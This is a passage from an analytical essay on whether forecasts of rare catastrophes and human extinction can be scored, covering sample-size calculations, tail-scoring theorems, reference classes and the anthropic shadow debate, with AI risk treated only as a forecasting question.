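These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so most of the luck in the comparison comes from the two getting different questions. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer the same questions, and an organiser can subtract one score from the other on each question. F and G give the same answer on every question with a true probability of 1% or more, so the difference on those questions is zero whatever happens, which removes nearly all the luck from the comparison.

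The essay does not work out this case, so the figures that follow are a fresh calculation. Take an event with a true probability p below ε. Under the logarithmic rule, F beats G by about ε − p if the event does not happen, and loses to him by ln(ε/p) if it does. Under the Brier rule, F gains ε² − p² in the first case and loses about 2(ε − p) in the second. Averaging over both outcomes, and over all values of p, gives F's advantage per question:

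Logarithmic: ∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

Brier: ∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3

The variance of the difference comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when the event happens:

Logarithmic: ∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

Brier: ∫₀^ε 4p(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3

F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when his total expected advantage is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the total score difference. The number of questions needed is 1.645² times the variance per question, divided by the square of the expected advantage per question. This gives 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score, or about 108,000 and 81,000 questions when ε = 0.01.

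| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Forecasts needed from each, different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Forecasts needed from each, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The factor 1.645 assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve. That may be a poor approximation here, because only about five events with a probability below 1% will happen among 100,000 such questions. Counting the rare events directly raises the requirement to about 140,000 questions for the logarithmic score and 100,000 for the Brier score. Both rules therefore need on the order of 100,000 questions, and the Brier score's apparent disadvantage disappears.

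F and G disagree on only 1,000 of those 100,000 questions, so the other 99,000 don't help tell them apart. If the organiser asks only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough.

Economists compare forecasters' scores question by question with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Lerch and colleagues use throughout their work. The test divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by the standard error of that difference, so any luck the forecasters share cancels out.

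The recalculation implies that the error is detectable by someone who sets out to detect it, rather than undetectable. A tournament with a thousand questions about unlikely events would be large but possible. The recalculation also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that scores are extremely sensitive to underestimates of rare events because a 0% forecast that proves wrong receives an infinite logarithmic penalty. The claim holds for forecasts of 0%, but for a tenfold error, exposing an underestimate takes only about half as many trials as exposing an overestimate. It takes 213 trials to expose someone who says 0.1% when the truth is 1%, and 445 to expose someone who says 1% when the truth is 0.1%.

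Much of their argument still holds, however. Real forecasters also disagree about ordinary questions, and luck on those questions again affects how their scores compare. Suppose F and G are equally good on ordinary events, but their answers typically differ by five percentage points. It would then take a mixed set of about 40 billion questions for the Brier score to reveal G's floor, even if both forecasters answered every one. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a good overall score about how someone handles probabilities below 1%. The organiser has to pick out the very low forecasts and compare those separately.

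The questions must also be independent. One financial crisis could make hundreds of banks fail together, so asking whether each of a thousand banks will fail this year gives fewer than a thousand independent trials. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand questions carry as much information as about 91 independent ones. The thought experiment also assumes that F knows every probability exactly, which makes him easier to tell from G than any real forecaster would be.

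### Forecasts of how bad a disaster will be

Many forecasts give a probability to each possible size of an outcome, such as the number of people an epidemic will kill, instead of answering a single yes-or-no question. The improbable large values are the tail of the distribution. Statisticians score such forecasts with rules like the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome exceeds each possible threshold.

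Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can be badly wrong about the most extreme outcomes and still score almost as well as the true distribution. Suppose a forecaster takes the true distribution and mixes in a small share, λ, of another with a heavier tail, meaning one that makes huge disasters far more probable. This worsens her expected score by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so she can make the penalty as small as she likes by shrinking λ. But however small λ is, the far end of her forecast has the shape of the heavier-tailed distribution.

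The proof covers any property that a blend of two distributions inherits from the more extreme one, such as the worst possible outcome. If one distribution allows at most a million deaths and the other allows eight billion, every blend of the two allows eight billion. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function makes the true value of such a property the uniquely best report. Variance has a similar problem, but statisticians can score two simpler quantities and compute the variance from them. Under mild conditions, no finite number of simpler quantities is enough to do the same for the worst possible outcome.

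The theorem applies to whether extinction is possible at all, because that is a question about the worst outcome with any chance of happening. Scores cannot reliably separate "impossible" from "extremely improbable". They could still separate a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast, because once someone fixes a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, the question is yes-or-no again and the Brier score works as usual. Under the theorem, for any given number of trials, some error in the tail is too small to detect. This is consistent with the first table, where the numbers grow as the probabilities shrink. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often need less extreme quantities, such as a high percentile, which are easier to score.

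Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules at once does not get around this result. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, partly get around it by keeping only the largest observations, dividing each by a high threshold taken from the data, and scoring forecasts of these ratios. Their method can tell heavier tails from lighter ones if the tail follows a power law, in which doubling the size of a disaster always cuts its probability by about the same factor. They try it on injury claims from car insurance, where there are many large claims to compare. Deaths are a harder case because a power law has no upper limit and the human population does, so the pattern must break somewhere below extinction, and data on smaller disasters may not show where.

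Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration in the tail directly, by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as forecast (occurrence) and whether those that exceed it are as large as forecast (severity). They applied these checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 weather stations in central Europe, comparing two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts. The method based on a logistic distribution had an overall score about 1% better than the other's, but it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain because its tail was too light. The other method was reliable for heavy rain. An analyst who looked only at the overall score would have picked the wrong method for predicting floods. The highest threshold, 15 millimetres, was roughly the 99.5th percentile of past measurements, which leaves about 400 cases above it.

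Separating occurrence from severity is also useful for extinction. In the XPT, the AI experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction from AI imply about a 25% chance of extinction if the catastrophe happens. The superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.38% imply about 18%. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about whether a catastrophe will happen, and much less about how often one would cause extinction. Survivors could check the forecasts of whether a catastrophe happens, but not soon. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats a common warning in this literature, which it traces to Lerch and colleagues, that judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

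### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

Judging forecasters only on the few disasters that have happened can reward someone who always predicts disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of that forecaster's predictions. Across all observations, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large, at 6.96 against 0.67. But on the largest 5% of observations, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

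This is called the forecaster's dilemma, and the public regularly puts forecasters in it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn people. The scientists were not acquitted until 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who expects a review only after a catastrophe does best to exaggerate its probability, since no one will check the forecast if nothing happens. The incentive is reversed when forecasts can be scored only if people survive, because the forecaster then does best to report a probability of zero.

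Forecasts of record-breaking weather can be scored only because local records fall somewhere on Earth all the time. An earlier study found that AI weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and by more when records fell by wider margins. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) replies that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show this pattern if researchers selected the cases that turned out extreme. The paper instead scores four AI systems on every eligible case in 2022, including false alarms, at 710 points in time across the world's land outside Antarctica. The AI systems beat a leading physics-based system at forecasting heat and cold records in almost every comparison. The paper could not use a forecast based only on past frequencies as a baseline, because it would give any new record zero probability. Such a forecast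 would also give human extinction zero probability, since it has never happened.

Even when every case is scored fairly, scores can favour forecasts that put too little probability on extreme events. For extinction, this limit matters more than anything else in this literature. Statisticians can weight a proper score towards the tail without making it improper, and in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this put the best forecaster back ahead of the extremist. But when no observation lies beyond the chosen threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster placed there, and whoever placed the least wins. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a heavy-tailed distribution and found that, as the threshold rose, some weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too light. Similarly, an immortal observer who has seen no extinctions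 will rank the lowest forecast first, as survivors would, even though she could score either outcome.

### Which past events could count as trials?

We have only one planet and no human extinctions to count, so we look for past events similar enough to serve as trials. This raises the reference class problem, because every event belongs to many classes, and the frequency differs from one to the next. To estimate the chance that a new ferry will sink within ten years, we could use the frequency of sinkings among all ferries, those from the same shipyard, or those on the same stormy route. We can't tell from the data which frequency is the probability for this ship. Narrower classes are usually more relevant, but they contain fewer cases.

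This problem is most obvious for frequentists, because they define probability relative to a class of events. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that other interpretations of probability face it too. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief must still decide which facts about the ferry her belief should depend on, and different choices give different probabilities.

The choice of reference class matters far more for extinction from AI than it does for ferries. AI as Normal Technology notes that estimates of car-accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data are used, a difference an insurer can tolerate. It then lists reference classes that people have proposed for AI: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people.

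Species extinctions offer plenty of cases in which the event happened, but the rate depends heavily on which species we count. It is much higher among species that came into competition with a more capable one than among all species. The experts disagree mostly about which of these classes describes humans and advanced AI, so past extinctions cannot settle the matter.

Transformations of the whole economy are closer to what people expect from AI, but there have been very few. If we count two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, humanity survived both. Compared with the claim that such transformations carry no extinction risk, this is 20-to-1 evidence only against estimates above 78% per transformation. Mass-casualty accidents are far more numerous, so we can use them to estimate how often technology kills thousands. To extend that estimate to the death of everyone, we would need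 to know how the frequency falls as the death toll rises, which is again the problem of the tail.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, defends the use of loose classes like these. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he considers whether Greece would leave the euro, which seemed possible in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and each of these has happened often enough to give a starting frequency. He makes the same argument about surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

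Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's list. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and they think we can learn nothing about either from the proposed classes. They make the same point about forecasters. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would be no reason to believe her.

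Tetlock's defence of loose reference classes is persuasive for Greece and the euro, largely because geopolitical forecasts resolve. Over hundreds of questions, forecasters can find out whether starting from such classes improves their scores. They have no such series of trials for extinction. A forecaster who averages the rates from three loose classes has a procedure she can explain to others, which has some value, but she has no evidence that it works for this kind of event.

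The classes do carry some information, so the reply goes too far in denying it. Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert agree to count 100 major past technologies, none of which ended humanity, as fair trials. This record favours zero risk over a 10% risk per technology by more than 37,000 to 1, but over a 1% risk by less than 3 to 1. A crude class can therefore rule out high estimates, but it provides little evidence about the range in which most of the XPT's forecasts lie. The expert can also refuse to count them as fair trials, arguing that AI differs from the other hundred in the one respect that matters. Even if she agrees to it, she and the sceptic are both assuming that survivors can treat the list as a fair sample, although nobody would be left to list a technology that had ended humanity.

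## Does our own survival distort the historical record?

Geologists estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt by dating old craters and layers of ash. If one of those eruptions had killed our ancestors, nobody would be here to date it. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that cannot appear in our record because they would have prevented our existence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this gap makes people underestimate the future risk of such catastrophes. If they are right, even a complete geological record would be a poor check on an estimate of extinction risk.

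### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model covers one stretch of the past, such as a million years. During that time, a catastrophe like the eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago happens with probability P. If it does, humans survive with probability Q. As an example, they choose P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1.

Imagine 1,000 planets with these probabilities. On 500 of them there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive it on 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and on 50 of these, or one in eleven, the inhabitants find an eruption in their past. In symbols, the chance that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is

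PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The actual probability of an eruption was one half, which Ćirković and colleagues conclude is 5.5 times "our initial estimate".

The general formula for this factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and it grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If people survive only one eruption in a hundred, the factor is about 50. If nobody can survive an eruption (Q = 0), observers never find one in their past, whether P is tiny or close to 1. Ćirković and colleagues therefore write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already explained the idea as an asymmetry between past and future. We could not find traces of a huge catastrophe in our recent past, even though one could happen in the near future.

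The argument applies only to hazards that could destroy our species or its ancestors, that are quite uncertain, and whose frequency we estimate mostly from records on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares. They point out that we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years. But they accept that telescope searches for asteroids now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. The Moon's craters offer another check in theory, although geologists cannot yet date enough of them precisely.

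### Two estimates designed to avoid the bias

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence about catastrophes beyond human control that would permanently sterilise a planet. They wanted evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival, and other planets provide it for most of these catastrophes. For example, no other planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and we would probably still be here if one had.

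The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so we could not see it happen elsewhere before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because a planet can form late only if its region of space has survived until then.

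They began with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t after the Big Bang. They multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the probability that a region survives until t if catastrophes come once every τ years on average. The result doesn't depend on how long observers usually take to evolve after a planet forms, which nobody knows. The chance of surviving that extra time is the same factor for early and late planets, so it cancels out.

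Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes happened every 2.5 billion years on average, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late. If they happened every 1.1 billion years, only 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. They also use this limit to estimate the risk from particle accelerators, which they put below one in a trillion a year, assuming that nature produces equivalent collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do.

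Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our own species instead. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes give a species a constant extinction rate μ per year, it survives for t years with probability e^(−μt). At a rate of 0.000069 a year, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is one in a million. At a rate of one in a hundred million, it is nearly 1. Our survival is therefore about a million times more probable under the lower rate, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper bound.

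With 10-to-1 evidence as the standard, the bound becomes 1 in 87,000. Counting the roughly two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers it to 1 in 870,000. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would add up to about 0.5% by 2100, and a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would add up to less than 0.01%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether the anthropic shadow could undermine this bound. Early humans could not date fossils, and a species may need a long time to develop science. If that always takes 200,000 years, any scientist who looks back will find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the past was.

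They modelled several ways a species might reach that stage. If a single chance step is enough, the nearly certain bound rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, even if the step usually takes billions of years. This is because the few species that develop science on a very dangerous planet are the ones that do so early. If species there typically last 1,000 years, the few that develop science will look back on a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

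The bound fails only if science takes a fixed or almost fixed time to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 485 million (the paper gives one in 200 million). They argue that science could hardly be less likely than that to develop early. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

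They also compared the bound with records that depend less on our existence. The highest estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below the bound. *Homo erectus* lasted for over 1.7 million years. Palaeontologists have counted 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The evidence on Toba also makes Q = 0.1 look too low for an eruption of that size. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse at the time. If Q were 0.9, the factor of 5.5 would fall to 1.06.

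### A coin, a dog and an observer on Mars

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that there is no bias to avoid. His model extends the single-eruption case to many generations. A supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large, and knows Q but not P. He finds in the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations and that life survived them all. Thomas says Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as someone who flips a coin many times should be confident that the chance of heads is close to the fraction of heads. To show this, he starts with the coin and changes one feature at a time.

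Suppose a man flips a coin repeatedly, knowing that his dog barks after any given head with probability 1 − Q. He counts ten heads, and she never barks. The chance of that was Q¹⁰ whether the coin was fair or biased, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. If he had not counted the heads, her silence would have suggested that there were few. In this analogy, a head represents an eruption, and a bark means the eruption was fatal.

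A hypothetical observer called Jill would live on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth and finds the same eruptions as Jack, and no fatal ones. She faces no anthropic shadow, because she would still have been there if life on Earth had ended. She can reason about eruptions as the man reasoned about heads. Unlike barks, eruptions affect how many people ever live, but Thomas argues that this should not change her estimate of P.

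Jack and Jill can share everything they know about the history of both planets, including the fact that Jack exists. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should affect their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt. Although Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, he should base his estimate on the evidence he has rather than on what he could have found.

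People who believe in the shadow often compare it to survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them had a fatal heart attack before 100, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because she chose them because they had reached that age. If she had instead picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, it would be strong evidence. Thomas grants that neither case exactly matches Jack's, but argues that a survivor's record can be uninformative or very informative, depending on how it came to our attention, so the comparison alone cannot settle the question.

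### One eruption in eleven periods

The numbers behind the factor of 5.5 also show why Thomas rejects the conclusion. Suppose Jack's record covers eleven periods of a million years each and contains exactly one eruption. He knows that Q is 0.1 and compares two hypotheses, P = 1/2 and P = 1/11.

In each period, a planet escapes a fatal eruption with probability 1 − 0.9P, which is 0.55 if P is 1/2 and 0.918 if P is 1/11. Its chance of surviving all eleven periods is 0.14% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11. Survival by itself therefore favours P = 1/11 over P = 1/2 by 281 to 1.

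We next take survival as given. If P is 1/2, survivors find an eruption in one period out of eleven on average, as in the original example, and 39% of them find exactly one in eleven periods. If P is 1/11, survivors find an eruption in one period out of 101 on average, and 10% of them find exactly one in eleven periods. Finding exactly one eruption in eleven periods therefore favours P = 1/2 over P = 1/11 by 3.9 to 1.

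Jack has both pieces of evidence, so he should combine them by dividing 281 by 3.9, which gives 72 to 1 in favour of P = 1/11. Getting one head in eleven coin flips favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same amount. The following table shows the calculation as a count of planets.

| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 139 | 39,103 |
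| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the past | 54 | 3,855 |

If P is 1/2, we should expect survivors to find a much lower frequency, about one eruption in eleven periods. But a forecaster who is estimating P knows only the record. If that record shows one eruption in eleven periods, the forecaster should expect P to be close to 1/11, because 3,855 of the 3,909 planets with such a record have the lower rate.

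Thomas attributes the mistake to base-rate neglect, which means updating on new evidence while forgetting how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. Jack's long line of ancestors already gives him strong reason to think that P is low before he looks at the geology. This is also true when Q = 0. A record with no fatal events is then like a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row, and Jack should conclude that P is close to zero. He will probably still underestimate P slightly, because zero is the lowest value it can have, but he would do the same with the coin's chance of landing heads.

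In fact, a formula in the 2010 paper leads to the same result. Ćirković and colleagues consider N possible disasters, each with probability α of happening and probability β of being lethal if it does. The chance that someone survives to see k disasters is proportional to

αᵏ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

The terms in α are the same as for k heads in N coin flips, so the value of α that best fits the record is k/N, the observed frequency. The lethality β is in a separate factor and doesn't affect this estimate. Survivors of many disasters do have some reason to think the disasters were not very lethal. According to the paper, the values of α and β among surviving planets should be "strongly biased". That is correct as a comparison with all planets, but it doesn't follow that survivors misjudge the disaster rate on their own planet.

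The shadow does remain a problem for judging other planets, although we need only Earth's rate to forecast our own future. In the table, half the planets had the higher rate at the start, but 99.6% of those still inhabited have the lower one. An inhabitant who assumed her planet was typical would badly underestimate the danger elsewhere. This problem was the main subject of the 2007 paper, in which Ćirković argued that Earth's record cannot show how often catastrophes strike habitable planets in general.

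### What Thomas changes in the two estimates

Thomas applies the same reasoning to the bound on natural extinction. Let T be the lifespan of our species and S the time it takes to develop science. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the shadow, they used the probability that humans would last until today, given that they lasted long enough to develop science:

Pr(T ≥ today | T ≥ S, μ)

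If science takes exactly 200,000 years and has only just arrived, this probability is 1 for every extinction rate μ, and the whole record seems uninformative. But the formula takes it for granted that humans lasted long enough to develop science, which would have been very improbable if μ were high. It also leaves out part of what we know, which is that science has already arrived. The likelihood of everything we know is

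Pr(T ≥ today and S ≤ today | μ) = F × e^(−μ × today)

where "today" is the age of our species in years and F is the chance that humans develop science by now if they survive. F is the same for every natural extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare two rates. The original likelihood remains, and the record still favours a rate of one in a hundred million over one of 1 in 14,000 by a million to one, even if science always takes 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to argue that such a fixed delay was implausible.

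The correction makes Tegmark and Bostrom's bound stricter. They had considered only how late Earth formed, given that observers evolved. Thomas also considers that our region of space has survived for 13.7 billion years. At 95% confidence, this raises the lower bound on the average time between catastrophes from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

The practical disagreement about natural risks is therefore small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the anthropic shadow could matter in principle but barely affects their bound, and Thomas thinks it doesn't affect the bound at all.

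### Is your own existence evidence about the risk?

Thomas's argument assumes that if Jill learned that the chance of an eruption was one half, she should have a credence of one half in each eruption before she looked at the record. Philosophers dispute this assumption when the event affects how many people exist, though it seems obvious.

Suppose you know that the world contains either 10 people or 100, and that you are one of them, but not which one. You then learn that you are Jacob. The probability of being Jacob is 1/10 in the smaller world and 1/100 in the larger, so learning this would be evidence for a small population, and therefore for whatever events keep the population small.

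This way of thinking leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because if our species had a vast future, we would be surprisingly early members of it. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to put the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or about 14% by 2100 if the risk stays constant. The paper concedes that the argument limits the number of future people rather than years, so humanity could still last a long time if birth rates fall.

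Other philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for a larger population. In the example, this makes the world of 100 people ten times as probable and exactly cancels the effect of learning that you are Jacob. Thomas instead thinks we should match our credences to known chances in ordinary situations, and need not worry much about what someone who has no idea who she is should believe. He accepts that this will be controversial.

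When Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called trammell used a small example to test whether the main theories support the anthropic shadow. A world lasts at most two years, with one person alive in each. The risk that it ends after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both seem equally likely at first. If you find yourself in the second year, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. The commenter showed that you also get 36% if you accept the self-indication assumption, or if you instead regard yourself as a random member of all the people who ever live. The probability would stay at 50% only under a rule that selects the year first and then selects among the worlds with someone alive in that year. The commenter doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

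*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post that reached a similar conclusion to Thomas's, also considers a possible defence of the anthropic shadow that depends on there being many inhabited worlds. Suppose the two-year example covered millions of planets that all face the same unknown risk. Some planets will reach the second year whichever risk is correct, so the fact that someone has survived is no longer evidence about the risk. A person who finds herself in the second year would then calculate the probability of the higher risk as follows.

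| How she reasons about who she is | One planet | Many planets with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the self-indication assumption | 36% | 36% |
| She is a random member of all people who ever live | 36% | 41% |
| She is a random member of the people alive in year two | 36% | 50% |

Only the bottom right-hand cell contains a full anthropic shadow, in which survival is no evidence at all. To reach that result, she has to exclude everyone who lived in the first year from the group she might have belonged to. The post concludes that saving the argument this way is technically possible but requires a strange and hard-to-define choice of whom to count. The other planets must also share our risk. They might do so for vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, but this is much less likely for volcanoes.

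Nearly all planets are unfit for life, yet we are not surprised to find ourselves on one that is fit, because we could not have lived anywhere else. Another participant in the forum discussion asked why our existence doesn't explain away our quiet geological past in the same way. The reply was that our existence is evidence both that Earth has a suitable atmosphere and that it rarely has fatal eruptions, but in neither case does it show that other planets are like ours. That seems right, and on balance Thomas has the stronger argument, though it rests on a view about chance and self-location that a determined opponent could reject.

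### Surviving the Cold War

Whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow, the evidence is much weaker for human-made risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of extinction risks sets out to assess both how likely each risk is and how robust the evidence for it is, and weak evidence for a human-made risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI are too new for it to cover.

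The bound can still be of some use when people have made a natural risk worse. Anyone who claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the old risk by at least 14. If the stricter bound of 1 in 870,000 is correct, the increase must be at least 870-fold.

We have decades of history with nuclear weapons. On Thomas's view, our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was safe, and we can measure the strength of that evidence in the usual way. A popular form of the shadow argument denies that it is evidence, because we could only have looked back on a history in which we survived. The table takes the Cold War as 45 years and compares several constant levels of extinction risk with no risk at all.

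| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 45 years | Evidence for no risk over this risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 115 to 1 |

If the shadow were complete, every ratio in the last column would be 1 to 1. The dispute therefore matters a great deal to someone who thinks the yearly risk was 10% but very little to someone who thinks it was 0.1%.

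The distortion also depends on whether the question is about extinction or about nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On that assumption, Q, the chance that humanity survives a nuclear war, is 0.999. Even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, survivors would then find nuclear wars in their past almost exactly as often as they happened. The absence of an all-out nuclear war since 1945 would therefore be ordinary evidence about how often such wars break out, whether or not the anthropic shadow is real.

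The shadow argument concerns whether any observers exist, and Ćirković notes that they need not be us. A war between the superpowers in 1962 therefore doesn't cast a shadow just because some people alive today would never have been born. If the argument concerned particular people, almost any past event that affected who was born would cast a shadow.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the chance that an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone at one in a thousand. They multiply this by one in three, the lower end of President Kennedy's odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, to get an extinction risk for 1962 of about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the upper bound they set, with near certainty, on natural risk. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this relies far more on speculation. The one in a thousand is the weakest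 part of the calculation, because we have no record of all-out nuclear wars from which to estimate how many would kill everyone, and correcting for the anthropic shadow would not give us one.

The record for advanced AI is even shorter. AI systems are also becoming more capable, so surviving the early ones provides little evidence about the risk from later ones.

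## What does an unscored estimate depend on?

Estimates of extinction risk from AI can stay biased because there is no outcome to correct a mistake in how someone produced them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, contrast this with election forecasting, where the results would reveal within a few elections that forecasters habitually overrated incumbents.

People may also reason differently once they stop expecting feedback. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. They attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirms their views as the risk of an embarrassing result falls. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger,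 the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested a reason for short-run agreement that doesn't involve bias. An exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its start, so people with opposite views of 2100 can expect the same results in the next two years.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute has measured how much the form of a question can change an estimate. To compare the XPT's participants with the public, it surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 2%.

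The researchers then went back to the same sample and asked the question in a different form. They first showed people eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
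| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to drift towards a number the person has just seen. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. Anchoring could distort both columns of the table. Examples like lightning pull answers down, but a request for a percentage may pull them up, because the percentages people use in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100.

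The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A cleaner design would also ask some people for percentages after showing them the examples, and others for odds without any examples. Karger described a later run that helps a little, in which the institute removed the least probable events from the list and several people again chose the lowest number on offer. They seem to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, and the researchers had set that lowest probability by choosing which events to include.

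The lower figures are therefore no more trustworthy than the higher ones. Even if we count only the five largest mass extinctions in the fossil record, there has been about one every 100 million years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 1.3 million that another begins naturally before 2100. Few respondents can have had in mind that a 1 in 15 million chance of human extinction from all causes would require humanity to survive at least 91% of such events, and would leave almost no risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

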